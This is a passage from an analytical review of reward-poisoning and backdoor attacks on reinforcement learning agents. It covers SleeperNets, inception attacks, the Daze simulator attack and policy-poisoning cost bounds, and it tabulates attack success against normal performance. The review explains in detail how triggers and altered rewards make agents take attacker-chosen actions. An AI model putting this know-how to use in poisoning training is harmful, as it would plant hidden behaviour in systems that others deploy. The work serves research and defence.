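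Values also change as the agent learns, which could cause trouble for algorithms that reuse old data. Suppose the attacker corrected a record when the robot expected only 6 from the Aisle. The stored reward for driving from a triggered Dock is then −0.9 × 6 = −5.4. Once the Aisle is worth 9.55, that record makes driving look worth 8.59 − 5.4 = 3.19, more than the 1 for the target action. The old correction cancels only part of the future value, so the agent will prefer to drive until enough newer records replace it. All the experiments in *SleeperNets* used PPO, which discards its data after each round, so they don't test this.

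The size of the rewards is another difficulty. An agent that earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99 can expect a return of 100, and to cancel that the attacker needs a reward of −99 in a task whose real rewards are all 1. Rathbun and colleagues call this the attack's main limitation, because a victim who looks for outliers could notice it. They later proved that the guarantee fails if the attacker must stay within the task's normal range of rewards.

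The theorem uses a bonus of 1 for the target action, but any positive bonus would work in any task. In the experiments, the bonus ranged from 0.05 in the trading task to 50 in a motorway-merging task. Rathbun and colleagues report that the attack was stable on most tasks but needed tuning on some. On the merging task with the full correction, doubling the bonus from 5 to 10 raised the success rate from 33.5% to 99.3%, whereas an ideal learner would have treated the two bonuses alike. These results give some support to Ma and colleagues' objection that the method, which Rathbun and colleagues call "universal", remains specific to each task and relies on expert knowledge.

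Part of the explanation may be exploration, because an agent can't learn that an action brings a high reward if it hardly ever tries it. If training includes 5,000 triggered steps and the agent takes the target action in 1% of them, it receives the bonus only 50 times. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on tasks with continuous actions can fail for this reason, so they let the attacker tamper with actions to make the target action more common. *SleeperNets* dismisses such tampering as having no theoretical benefit. Both positions can be correct, because forcing an agent to take an action doesn't change the action's value but does give the agent more chances to learn it.

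The most serious gap concerns neural networks. The proofs assume that a policy can choose its actions for a normal state and its triggered version independently, as if it looked each one up in a table, but a network uses the same parameters for both. At a normal Dock it has to learn a value of 8.59 and drive, while at a triggered Dock it has to learn a value of 1 and hand over the parcel, even though the two images may differ by only a few pixels. An update for one will usually shift its output for the other. Even if the best policy for the poisoned problem is harmless, the network may be unable to represent it or may take much longer to learn it. The earlier argument about competing tasks and unstable training still applies here.

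Rathbun and colleagues partly recognise the problem. They suspect that fully cancelling future rewards may make it harder for a network to generalise, so their attack has a setting that weakens the cancellation. Weakening it keeps the rewards closer to normal, but the lemmas then no longer hold exactly. So even in this attack, the attacker may have to choose between rewards that are right in theory and rewards that a network can learn from.

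### Conditions that later work has dropped

In their paper on inception attacks, Rathbun and colleagues remove the need for unlimited rewards by having the attacker change which action appears to have led to a good outcome. In the poisoned problem, the target action at a triggered state leads to whatever the *best* action would have led to. At a triggered Dock, for example, handing over the parcel would seem to take the robot into the Aisle, with all the reward that usually follows. The target action is then at least as good as any other before the attacker adds a bonus, so the bonus can stay within the task's normal range.

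They again prove that the target action is optimal in triggered states and that the poisoned problem and the real task have the same optimal policies in normal states. But the supporting lemma is weaker. In *SleeperNets*, every policy has the same value in normal states of the poisoned problem as in the real task, whereas the inception attack guarantees this only for optimal policies. Other policies may seem better than they are, because a triggered step can give the agent the outcome of a better action than it would have chosen itself. An agent that stops learning early could therefore do well on the poisoned problem and less well on the real task. The attacker also still needs accurate values to estimate which actions are best.

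In their study of malicious simulators, Rathbun and colleagues designed an attack called Daze that neither changes the rewards nor observes them. If the agent ignores the target action at a triggered state, the simulator carries out random actions for a while. If the agent takes the target action, the simulator carries on as if there had been no trigger. At a triggered Dock, ignoring the target action leads to one random choice between handing over and driving, worth about 6.80 on average. Choosing "hand over" leaves the robot free to drive as usual, which is worth 8.59, so the robot learns to choose it.

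They prove that, under this attack, any policy that is optimal in the poisoned problem always takes the target action when triggered and is also optimal in the real task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy. They regard this as a weak condition, and it doesn't have to hold in every state. For example, a random choice is harmless at a fork between two equally long paths, but the attack should still work if random actions are likely to reduce the agent's reward later on.

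Daze also covers continuous actions. The theorems in *SleeperNets* assume a reward for exactly matching the target action, but an agent that picks a steering angle from a continuous range will almost never match it exactly. When Rathbun and colleagues adapted the older attack to reward closeness instead, it succeeded less than 8% of the time on three standard robotics tasks, though it succeeded much more often on two others.

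| | Dynamic rewards | Inception | Daze |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Observations and rewards | Observations, recorded actions and rewards | Observations and the effects of actions |
| Size of the altered rewards | Unlimited | Within the task's range | No altered rewards |
| Needs estimates of value | Yes | Yes | No |
| Actions covered by the proof | Discrete | Discrete | Discrete and continuous |
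| Trigger must never occur naturally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learner must reach the optimum | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the three proofs covers what happens during training, or networks that generalise between states. Giving the attacker more abilities, such as falsifying actions or controlling the simulator, doesn't help with either. Ma and colleagues address what happens during training by delaying the attack and changing the reward sparingly, but they offer no comparable guarantee about the best policy.

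The theorems also assume that the attacker has direct control over the victim's training process, as Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge in the published version of *SleeperNets*. They defend this assumption by citing the 5,175 breaches counted in a 2024 report by the telecoms company Verizon. Intrusions are common by that count, but it doesn't show how many of them would let someone rewrite the rewards of a training run.

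Foley and colleagues' attacker could change only observations, so none of these remedies was available. Each poisoned observation came with whatever reward the game gave, and the attacker couldn't offset its effect on the value of other states. *SleeperNets* shows that the trade-off can be avoided when an attacker can rewrite rewards freely and the agent learns perfectly, which doesn't refute their claim about the attack they studied.

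## The view that the task and the attacker's limits set the price

On a third view, the trade-off between attack success and normal performance varies with how much the agent would lose by taking the target action and with which parts of the data the attacker can change to make up for that loss.

### When rewards have a ceiling

Many tasks keep rewards within a narrow range, and many training programs clip or rescale rewards. If the program clips rewards at 1, a bonus of 40 becomes 1. In their paper on inception attacks, Rathbun and colleagues asked what an attacker can achieve while keeping rewards within the task's normal range. Older attacks ignored that range. On the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards run from 0 to 1, they inserted rewards as low as −5 and as high as 6, which a simple range check would catch.

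Rathbun and colleagues use a small task to show what the ceiling does. At Start, the target action ends the episode with no reward. The other action leads to a state called Prosper, which pays 1 at every later step, so it is worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, that comes to 99. When the trigger is present at Start, the attacker can at most set the reward to 1 for the target action and 0 for the other. The agent ignores the trigger because 99 is greater than 1. Reward changes at Start fail for this reason whenever γ is above 0.5, whether the poisoning is static or dynamic, because clipping turns both into the same rewards of 1 and 0.

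The same comparison works in any triggered state. If L and U are the lowest and highest permitted rewards, changing the reward at that step is enough only when

U − L > γ × (value after the best other action − value after the target action)

The left side is the range of the task's rewards, and the right side is the future reward the agent loses by obeying the trigger. The warehouse robot's rewards run from 0 to 10. Handing over the parcel ends the episode, while driving leads to an Aisle with a value of 9.55, so the right side is 0.9 × 9.55 = 8.59. This is less than 10, so an attacker who sets the reward for handing over at a triggered Dock to 10 would succeed without breaking the limit. Tasks with long horizons and irreversible mistakes are much harder to poison this way.

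The failed attack at Start does no damage, since the agent goes to Prosper with or without the trigger. The attacker could succeed by cutting the rewards at Prosper to 0, but the agent would then have no reason to go there in ordinary episodes either. The ceiling and the attacker's need to preserve normal performance together protect this agent.

### Attacks that need no large rewards

An inception attack makes the target action appear to have the same outcome as the best action. At a triggered Start, the target action appears to lead to Prosper, so it is worth 99 plus a bonus of 1, while the other action is worth 99. Because the two actions are equal without the bonus, the target action has the higher value at every γ.

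The attacker searches finished episodes for steps where the agent did well and rewrites those records so that the agent seems to have seen the trigger and taken the target action. Rathbun and colleagues train a separate value network to find such steps.

The reward limit still matters because the attacker, as in *SleeperNets*, has to correct the reward just before a triggered state. Here the correction deducts the discounted bonus, and the corrected reward can't go below the floor. With a range of 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and a previous reward of 0.3, the largest bonus is 0.3/0.99, or about 0.30. Penalising other actions requires raising the previous reward, which allows a penalty of up to about 0.71. If the previous and current rewards are both 0, as they often are in tasks with rare rewards, the formula allows neither a bonus nor a penalty, and the target action only ties with the best one. The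 version that Rathbun and colleagues tested instead inserts the highest or lowest reward seen so far and clips the correction to the same range, so some of the poison can affect normal states. They report that this made the attack more successful with similar normal performance.

They also suggest why some tasks were easier to poison than others. In Breakout, a player can often stand still for several steps without harm. In Frogger, moving down at the wrong moment can end the game at once. In the motorway-merging task, all permitted rewards are positive, so the attacker can't punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. These explanations were offered after the fact and not tested in controlled comparisons, but they fit the view that the task affects the trade-off between attack success and normal performance.

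Daze, the attack through a malicious simulator, avoids the ceiling because it does not change rewards. When the trigger appears at Start, the target action lets the agent choose Prosper and is worth 99, while the other action leads to a random choice worth 49.5 on average. The agent therefore learns to take the target action, even though that action would end the episode outside the simulator.

Under this attack, the agent never experiences the real consequences of the target action in a triggered state, so what matters is how badly the task punishes random behaviour, not how badly it punishes the target action. A few random movements can make a walking robot fall over, which gives the attacker a strong threat. In a more forgiving task, the simulator may have to keep the agent acting randomly for longer. Rathbun and colleagues have the simulator mark the agent's observations during this period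 so that the agent can tell these states from normal ones.

Other attackers may control physical properties of the environment, such as gravity or surface friction, as in *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022). The attacker in that paper wants the agent to adopt a chosen policy while keeping the environment close to its natural state, and the cost function adds up the distance from each goal. This attack has no trigger, but it shows why a single measure such as the poisoning rate can't compare attackers with different kinds of access. A small change in friction affects every step of training, even though the attacker hasn't directly altered any individual record.

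### Control over part of the observation

Someone who attacks a robot by sticking a printed patch on the floor can change only what the robot's camera sees. The robot in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* combines a camera image with 36 distance readings from a laser scanner. The patch changes the image but not the distances. Those vary with the robot's position, so the same patch is part of a different overall observation each time.

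This is consistent with the theorems about optimal policies. Each triggered observation still corresponds to one normal observation, so the best policy for the poisoned problem can still take the target action whenever the trigger appears. That policy is hard to learn because the training data contain the patch with only some combinations of distances, and the network has to recognise it with others.

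The proposed remedy is to train with varied patches from an image generator and to change their brightness, size and angle. On a real robot, the attack succeeded only about half as often when a single fixed patch replaced the generated ones. The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that averaging over many patches makes the attack less sensitive to the other sensors, but it states the key inequality without deriving it.

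The attacker in these tests was also more powerful than the one the paper describes, who can only add visual triggers to a small fraction of the training data and can't change the reward function. The training procedure adds a loss that pushes the policy directly towards the target behaviour at the poisoned steps. Someone who could only add patches to images couldn't add that loss. The experiment is good evidence that fixed triggers are unreliable when other sensors vary, but weaker evidence that an attacker with so little access could overcome the problem.

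### The least change that works

Researchers have also calculated the price directly. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, consider a victim who learns from a fixed set of records. The victim estimates the transition probabilities and the average reward for each action in each state, then computes the best policy for the estimated task. The attacker knows the records and the method, can change any reward, and wants the victim to learn a target policy π†. The attacker's problem is:

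minimise the size of the changes to the rewards

subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a

The margin ε makes the target policy π† the only optimal one. An attacker who wants good normal performance can have π† take the usual best action everywhere except at the chosen states. Attack success and normal performance are then fixed requirements, and only the amount of change to the training data varies. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the smallest change that meets both requirements. If rewards have no limits, a solution always exists.

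The warehouse robot makes a small example. Suppose the data contain 100 records each of handing over at the Dock, driving from the Dock and shelving in the Aisle. The attacker wants the robot always to hand over its parcel, with a margin of 1. Handing over is worth 5. Driving is now worth 8.01 instead of 8.59, because a failed shelving attempt returns the robot to a Dock where it will hand over. Let the attacker raise the average reward for handing over by x, lower the one for driving by y and lower the one for shelving by z. The condition is

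5 + x ≥ (8.01 + 0.162x − y − 0.9z) + 1

or 0.838x + y + 0.9z ≥ 4.01. The term 0.162x appears because a higher reward for handing over also makes a return to the Dock more attractive. The cheapest solution depends on how the attacker measures cost.

| What the attacker minimises | Handing over | Driving | Shelving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | 0 | −4.01 | 0 |
| Sum of squared changes | +1.34 | −1.60 | −1.44 |
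| Largest single change | +1.46 | −1.46 | −1.46 |

The smallest total change is 100 × 4.01 = 401, all of it in the driving records. An attacker who wants to avoid conspicuous rewards can instead spread the changes so that none exceeds 1.46.

The answer also depends on how often each action appears in the data. If there were 900 driving records, at least as many shelving records and still only 100 records of handing over, lowering the reward for driving would require changes totalling 3,609. Raising the reward for handing over by 4.79 would require a total of only 479. An attacker can misrepresent an action that the robot has rarely tried with less total change, because only a few records determine its average reward.

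For a backdoor, the attacker treats a triggered Dock as a separate state. The robot should still drive from normal Docks, so driving is worth 8.59 and the attacker has to make up a difference of 8.59 + 1 − 5 = 4.59. With ten records of each action at triggered Docks, the smallest total change needed is about 46. These few records are enough because this victim learns each state only from that state's records. A neural network might need many more.

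Ma, Sun and colleagues prove general bounds on the cost. Let Δ be the largest amount by which the target action falls short of the best alternative in any state, plus the margin. In the first version of the example, Δ = 8.59 − 5 + 1 = 4.59. For the total change, the bounds are

½(1 − γ) × Δ × (fewest records of any action in any state) ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) × Δ × (all records)

This gives a range from 23 to 1,308, which is too wide to predict the true figure of 401. But the bounds show that the required change to the rewards rises in proportion to Δ, so an attacker must change them far more to make the agent choose a disastrous action than one almost as good as its usual choice. Foley and colleagues found something similar in Seaquest, where the target action "up-right" did no apparent harm and "down" did a lot, although they altered pixels rather than rewards.

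Another example from Ma, Sun and colleagues shows that the amount of change is a poor guide to its effect. An agent moves between two states, earning 1 when it stays where it is and 0 when it moves. Their attack swaps these rewards, so the agent learns to move every time. They compare this with reward shaping, a standard technique for speeding up learning without changing the best policy, which here lowers the reward for staying to 0 and the reward for moving to −1. Both procedures change all four rewards by exactly 1, but the attack reverses the agent's behaviour, while shaping preserves it and makes the calculation converge in a single round.

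Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reach a related result for availability attacks. Suppose an attacker adds the same amount to the reward at randomly chosen steps, a fraction p of the total. If the agent always finds the best policy for the rewards it sees, the attacker can make it prefer a bad policy to a good one only by adding more than

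(difference in return) / (p × difference in episode length)

Suppose the good policy earns 100 more per episode than the bad one, their episodes differ in length by 50 steps, and the attacker alters 10% of steps. The attacker then has to add or subtract more than 20 at each altered step. If it adds when it should subtract, or the reverse, the good policy looks even better. If all episodes have the same length, no amount is enough, because every policy gains or loses equally. This supports the view that heavy modification isn't harmful in itself, but only for a learner that finds the best policy despite any noise. A real network could still struggle with large random rewards.

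### Targets that a small budget can't force

An attacker can poison a fixed data set once, but may have to keep intervening if the agent continues to collect data. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), by Rakhsha and colleagues, extends the problem to such agents and to attackers who change the transitions as well as the rewards. It points out that poisoning is mathematically equivalent to teaching, with the attacker as the teacher. A longer version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), gives lower and upper bounds on the effort an attack requires.

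The amount of tampering needed to control a learning agent can grow more slowly than the length of its training. If the attacker makes only unwanted actions look bad, there is nothing to change at steps where the agent already does what the attacker wants. A good learner takes unwanted actions less and less often, so the attacker intervenes less and less. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proves that when rewards are unbounded, an attacker who changes only rewards can force any target policy with a total amount of tampering that grows no faster than √T, where T is the length of training. Ignoring constants, that is 100 for a T of 10,000 and 1,000 for a T of 1,000,000, so the average per unit of training falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

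They obtain the same rate for bounded rewards when the attacker can manipulate both rewards and actions, even with no prior knowledge of the task. They also give an example of a target policy that an attacker can't force through rewards alone without extensive manipulation. In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which studies attacks that change only actions, Liu and Lai note that their guarantee holds only for some target policies, and that for others the amount of manipulation may grow in proportion to the length of training.

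Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues provide a test for whether an attacker who changes only rewards can force a given policy cheaply. "Cheaply" means that the total cost grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The test applies to linear Markov decision processes, in which a fixed list of numerical features describes each action in each state, and rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of those features. It asks whether a set of false rewards exists that meets three conditions:

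- In every state the target policy visits, the target action beats every other action by at least ε.
- The reward for taking the target action in those states stays the same.
- The weights that define the false rewards stay within a fixed limit.

If the largest possible ε is above zero, an attack can succeed with little total change to the training data against any learner whose average loss from wrong choices shrinks to zero. If it is zero or below, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the task "intrinsically robust". A successful attack then requires a total change proportional to the length of training, even if the learner has no defences.

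A task can be robust because of how its features are arranged. Suppose a car can steer left, straight or right, and the reward is a weighted sum of a constant and the steering angle. The reward for going straight is always halfway between the other two, so no false rewards of this form can make "straight" the single best action.

The second condition helps explain why adding a backdoor can be harder than changing the whole policy. If the attacker wants the agent to end every episode at Start, the target policy never visits Prosper, so the attacker can cut the rewards there. If the agent should end the episode at Start only when the trigger is present, the target policy still visits Prosper in ordinary episodes, and the rewards there have to stay the same. In a 100-step episode without discounting, Prosper is worth 99. An attacker who can change each reward by at most 1 can't make ending the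 episode at the triggered Start more rewarding than going on to Prosper.

Such limits can create a sharp threshold. In earlier work on tasks with a finite number of states and actions, Zhang and colleagues capped the change to each reward. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues recover that result from their own test. If the cap is C and the critical value for a given task and target policy is C\*, the largest margin is

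ε = 2(C − C\*)/(1 + γ)

An attack that needs only small changes to the training data exists just above C\* but not just below it, so experiments on either side of such a threshold could easily seem to contradict each other.

The attack cost also rises when the attacker doesn't know the task and has to estimate it during training. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' guarantee for this case allows the cost to grow as T^(3/4), where T is now the number of episodes. For 10,000 episodes that is 1,000, ignoring constants, compared with 100 for a cost that grows as √T. The guarantee depends on several conditions, and when their procedure fails to find an attack, another may still exist.

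Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the theory on three simulated control tasks, using a neural network to learn features that made each task approximately linear. The agent learned the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of the cases where the test predicted vulnerability, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of the cases where it predicted robustness. But the learned features differed from run to run, and the same task could be vulnerable in one run and robust in another. Robustness therefore depends partly on how an agent represents the task, and the researchers caution that it may not carry over to the original, non-linear task.

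### How a defender can use the cheapest attack

A defender who knows that the attacker wants to save effort can infer something about the original rewards from the poisoned ones. In the first version of the robot example, the attack that takes the least effort leaves driving worth 4 and handing over worth 5. This gap is exactly the chosen margin of 1, so lowering the value of driving further would have wasted effort. A defender who notices the gap can infer that driving may originally have been worth more, but not how much more.

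Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, build a defence on this idea. It assumes the attacker made the smallest change to the rewards that would achieve the attack's goal, considers every set of true rewards consistent with that, and picks the policy with the best worst-case return. They prove that this policy's return on the true rewards is at least as high as its return on the poisoned ones, whereas an undefended agent can do arbitrarily badly. In an example with four states, their policy scored 0.03 on the true rewards, against 0.34 for the best possible policy.

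The defender has to guess an upper limit for the attacker's margin. If the guess is too low, the defender chooses exactly the policy the attacker wanted. If it is too high and nobody has attacked, the defender may reject a policy that was the best. An attacker who expects this defence can use a larger margin, but each extra point adds 100 to the total change in the robot's data. Banihashem and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the rewards after the attack made the defence less effective, because it blurred the exact gaps that the method relies on. Their results apply to small tasks in which the agent can reach every state and the attacker makes the least possible change to force a complete policy. An attacker who plants a backdoor with larger changes than necessary would not leave such exact gaps.

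## Whether more poison brings more success and more harm

If heavy modification ruins an agent, more poison should make an attack more successful and leave the agent worse at its real task. An attacker can add poison by making each false reward larger or by poisoning more steps. Researchers have varied both in games, driving simulators and simulated robots. Some tasks show the expected pattern, many show only one of the two effects, and a few show the reverse.

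### Larger rewards

In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues tested TrojDRL-W, the version of TrojDRL that never overrides the agent's actions, on six tasks. In each task, they used two values of c, the size of the attack's fixed reward bonus or penalty, and kept the limit on the poisoning rate the same.

| Task | c | Attack success | Normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 5 → 10 | 18.1% → 73.0% | 96.2% → 26.6% |
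| Highway Merge | 30 → 40 | 17.3% → 57.2% | 95.3% → 91.4% |
| Breakout | 1 → 5 | 98.5% → 99.8% | 99.4% → 97.7% |
| Q\*bert | 1 → 5 | 88.2% → 98.4% | 100% → 100% |
| Safety Car (a small robot car) | 0.5 → 1 | 71.7% → 86.7% | 78.2% → 81.3% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.05 → 0.1 | 93.3% → 97.5% | 100% → 100% |

Attack success rose in all six tasks. Normal performance fell in three, and the fall was large only in Car Racing, where the target action was "turn right" and one wrong turn can easily make the car spin out.

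The average success of 73% in Car Racing comes from training runs with very different outcomes, although the result taken alone looks like the collapse that Foley and colleagues warned about. The standard deviation over the three runs is 47 percentage points, and the only success rates that fit both figures are about 100%, 100% and 19%. The spread in normal performance is harder to interpret because the paper gives it as 26 points in one table and 62 in another.

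A better test is to compare attacks on the same task with the same bonus. Rathbun and colleagues also ran SleeperNets with full, half and no cancellation of future rewards. The more the attack cancels, the more it changes the rewards. These are the results for Car Racing with c = 10 and a poisoning rate of up to 0.5%:

| Attack | Attack success | Normal performance |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL-W | 73.0% | 26.6% |
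| SleeperNets, no cancellation | 22.3% | 98.4% |
| SleeperNets, half cancellation | 73.7% | 94.1% |
| SleeperNets, full cancellation | 100% | 97.0% |

With full cancellation, the attack worked every time and did almost no damage. If large changes were harmful in themselves, full cancellation should have done the most damage. This result is the best experimental support for the view that badly chosen rewards cause the harm.

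The cancellation mattered much less elsewhere. In Breakout and Safety Car, SleeperNets reached 100% success without it at both bonus sizes, and in Bitcoin trading it reached at least 99.9%. In Highway Merge, the average success of 33.5% at the smaller bonus with full cancellation came from one run that succeeded and two that failed. An all-or-nothing result that depends on the random seed fits poorly with the theorem about optimal policies, which describes only where training should end up.

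Rathbun and colleagues also tested five reward sizes in Highway Merge at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. As the reward size c rose from 10 to 50, TrojDRL-W's success went from 4% to 11%, 31%, 57% and 57%, while normal performance went from 98% to 95%, 95%, 90% and 91%. This is the clearest example of a gradual trade-off, though a mild one. Attack success rose by about 52 percentage points and normal performance fell by about seven, with both levelling off at the two largest reward sizes. With the cancellation switched off, SleeperNets' success rose from 84% to 100% over the same range, and normal performance stayed between 98% and 99%.

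### Six tasks at the best settings

For their main comparison, Rathbun and colleagues picked each attack's best result in each task. The third attack, BadRL-M, is a version of BadRL that uses a hand-made trigger. BadRL poisons only selected states. Each cell gives attack success, then normal performance.

| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |
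| Safety Car | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
| Breakout | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
| Q\*bert | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |

More successful attacks did not generally reduce the agent's normal performance more. SleeperNets had the highest success in every task, and its normal performance was never more than 1.1 percentage points below the highest for any attack. BadRL-M beat it on normal performance in only two tasks, and in one of them, Highway Merge, this was because BadRL-M had almost no effect on the agent. Results also differed greatly between tasks. TrojDRL-W succeeded almost every time in Breakout but little more than half the time in Highway Merge, as one would expect if the trade-off between success and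 normal performance depends on the task.

The comparison favours SleeperNets, though. Its best result was chosen from six settings per task (two bonuses and three strengths of cancellation), while TrojDRL and BadRL had only two each. Rathbun and colleagues based the bonuses on how those two attacks performed. The lower bonus was the smallest at which they had some success, and the higher was about the largest they could use before doing serious damage. The exception was Highway Merge, where SleeperNets used smaller bonuses. So the table shows how TrojDRL and BadRL behave close to the point of failure, where a trade-off is most likely to appear, and not over their whole range.

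Averages over three runs are also weak evidence when the runs differ this much. In Safety Car, the standard deviations for normal performance range from 25 to 39 percentage points, so the gap between 96.5% and 81.3% could easily be due to chance. In Bitcoin trading and Q\*bert, all three attacks score 100% on normal performance, where the measure is capped, so any difference between them is hidden.

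The amount of poison wasn't really fixed either, because all three attacks stopped poisoning whenever their success reached 100%. A successful attack soon used far less than its limit, while a struggling one kept poisoning. In Breakout, for example, SleeperNets started with a limit of 0.03% and ended with a rate of 0.001%. Agents that received a lot of poison may therefore look bad partly because the attacks on them were going badly, which would exaggerate any link between the amount of poison and the harm.

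### More poisoned steps

Rathbun and colleagues varied the poisoning rate directly in Highway Merge, with c fixed at 40. The target action was to merge right, although the agent's task is to move left and make room for a car joining the motorway. (The printed table swaps the labels of the TrojDRL and BadRL rows, as the paper's text and its other results show. The figures here follow the text.)

| Poisoning rate | TrojDRL-W: success / normal performance | SleeperNets: success / normal performance |
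|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.7% / 98.9% | 1.1% / 99.9% |
| 0.25% | 5.0% / 97.1% | 95.1% / 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 57.2% / 88.7% | 100% / 99.1% |
| 1% | 73.0% / 82.4% | 100% / 96.5% |
| 2.5% | 92.1% / 89.1% | 100% / 98.0% |
| 5% | 83.9% / 64.8% | 99.9% / 77.4% |

TrojDRL-W passed 90% attack success only at a poisoning rate of 2.5%, where the agent lost 11% of its normal return. SleeperNets passed 95% at a tenth of that rate, with a loss of about 1%. Up to 2.5%, more poison made TrojDRL-W more successful but did not steadily increase the harm. Normal performance was lower at 1% than at 2.5%.

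At a 5% poisoning rate, TrojDRL-W became less successful, and the agent lost more than a third of its return. SleeperNets still succeeded, but the agent's normal performance dropped to 77%, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. Those two figures would fit two nearly unharmed agents and one that kept only about 35% of its return. The SleeperNets result is some of the best evidence that heavy poisoning ruins agents, because the attack was otherwise working well and only the rate had changed.

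This result doesn't contradict the theorem in *SleeperNets*, because Rathbun and colleagues switched off the cancellation of future rewards for this test so that all the attacks would use rewards of the same size. The theorem implies that the poisoning rate shouldn't matter when the attacker corrects the rewards exactly. They could have tested this by running the same six rates with full cancellation, but they did not.

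Switching off the cancellation also makes it harder to say why SleeperNets did so much better than TrojDRL-W. SleeperNets still corrects the reward just before each triggered state, which may have helped. It also adds the trigger to the records after the episode has ended, so the trigger cannot cause a crash during training. TrojDRL-W shows the agent the trigger while it is driving, so an agent that has begun to learn the target action will merge right and may crash. Some of the harm from TrojDRL-W could therefore come from disrupted episodes rather than from what the agent learned from the rewards.

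In Q\*bert, attack success rose sharply over a small range of poisoning rates. Rathbun and colleagues tested Q-Incept, the working version of their inception attack, at five rates. Success was 21% at a rate of 0.01%, 98% at 0.03% and 100% from 0.05% to 0.3%. The average game score rose from 16,374 at the lowest rate to 18,381 at the highest. That rise probably means little, because unpoisoned agents in a later study of the same game averaged 17,322, with a standard deviation of 1,773. But there is no sign that thirty times as much poison lowered the score.

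Rathbun and colleagues tested a larger grid of settings for Daze, the attack through a malicious simulator, on the one-legged robot Hopper. They varied the poisoning rate and a "daze factor", which sets how long the agent must act at random after ignoring the target action.

| Daze factor | Success at 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 40% | 25% |
| 4 | 80% | 89% | 70% | 55% |
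| 8 | 87% | 94% | 92% | 86% |
| 16 | 95% | 98% | 96% | 86% |

A longer punishment made the attack more successful at nearly every rate. More frequent triggers did not help, and success was lower at 2% than at 1% at every punishment length. Normal performance dropped clearly only when the highest rate was combined with the longest punishment, where the average return was 1,408, compared with 2,085 for an unpoisoned agent. Rathbun and colleagues conclude that the rate only has to be high enough, and that raising it further "only increases training instability". Success did drop, but their explanation is a guess, because they measured final results and not the stability of training.

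The returns in this grid are also very noisy. With a rate of 1% and a daze factor of 8, Daze's agents averaged 1,926 here but 2,322 in the paper's main comparison. Differences of a few hundred points between neighbouring cells are therefore weak evidence about harm.

### Where more poison made attacks fail

More poison can make an attack much less successful when the attacker must keep rewards within the task's normal range. In their paper on inception attacks, Rathbun and colleagues compared Q-Incept, SleeperNets and TrojDRL under this limit, at two poisoning rates in each of seven tasks, and averaged each result over five training runs. In one of the tasks, CAGE-2, the agent defends a simulated computer network.

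| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept success | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frogger | 0.1% → 0.3% | 89.5% → 100% | 45.9% → 0% | 44.0% → 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.1% → 0.3% | 60.1% → 100% | 42.7% → 11.3% | 48.9% → 13.5% |
| Q\*bert | 0.1% → 0.3% | 100% → 100% | 20.0% → 55.6% | 15.4% → 22.5% |
| Breakout | 0.05% → 0.1% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 99.1% → 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.05% → 0.1% | 100% → 100% | 84.0% → 87.0% | 53.4% → 54.0% |
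| CAGE-2 | 0.5% → 1% | 30.6% → 93.2% | 0% → 0.1% | 0% → 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 7.5% → 10% | 53.0% → 61.6% | 1.5% → 1.5% | 3.3% → 1.2% |

In Frogger, tripling the rate cut SleeperNets' success from 46% to 0%. All five runs at the higher rate failed, so the drop isn't due to chance. The fall in Pacman is less certain, because the standard deviation at the lower rate was 41 percentage points. Q-Incept's rise in Frogger may be smaller than it looks. The later paper on malicious simulators gives 99.2% instead of 89.5%, with the same standard deviation and return, so one of the two figures is probably an error.

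A likely reason for the fall is that the agent had more chances to learn to ignore the trigger. If the permitted rewards can't make up for a fatal move down, ignoring the trigger is the best policy for the poisoned problem. An agent that has seen the trigger only a few times may still be following the immediate reward. Rathbun and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the argument about reward ceilings.

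This result fits the instability argument less well. The agents on which SleeperNets failed in Frogger still averaged 367 points, compared with 413 at the lower rate and 380 for unpoisoned agents in the later study. In Pacman, the agents' average score rose from 585 to 666 as the attack failed. These agents still played well and had mostly stopped responding to the trigger.

CAGE-2 shows what can happen when an attacker keeps adding poison to an attack that doesn't work. The table lists attack success and then the agent's average return at four poisoning rates. A less negative return is better.

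| Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30% / −48.6 | 0% / −57.8 | 0% / −39.3 |
| 1% | 93% / −45.5 | 0.1% / −50.2 | 5.6% / −53.1 |
| 1.5% | 100% / −51.0 | 0.5% / −41.4 | 2.2% / −52.8 |
| 2% | 99% / −49.4 | 1.9% / −50.7 | 5.1% / −64.4 |

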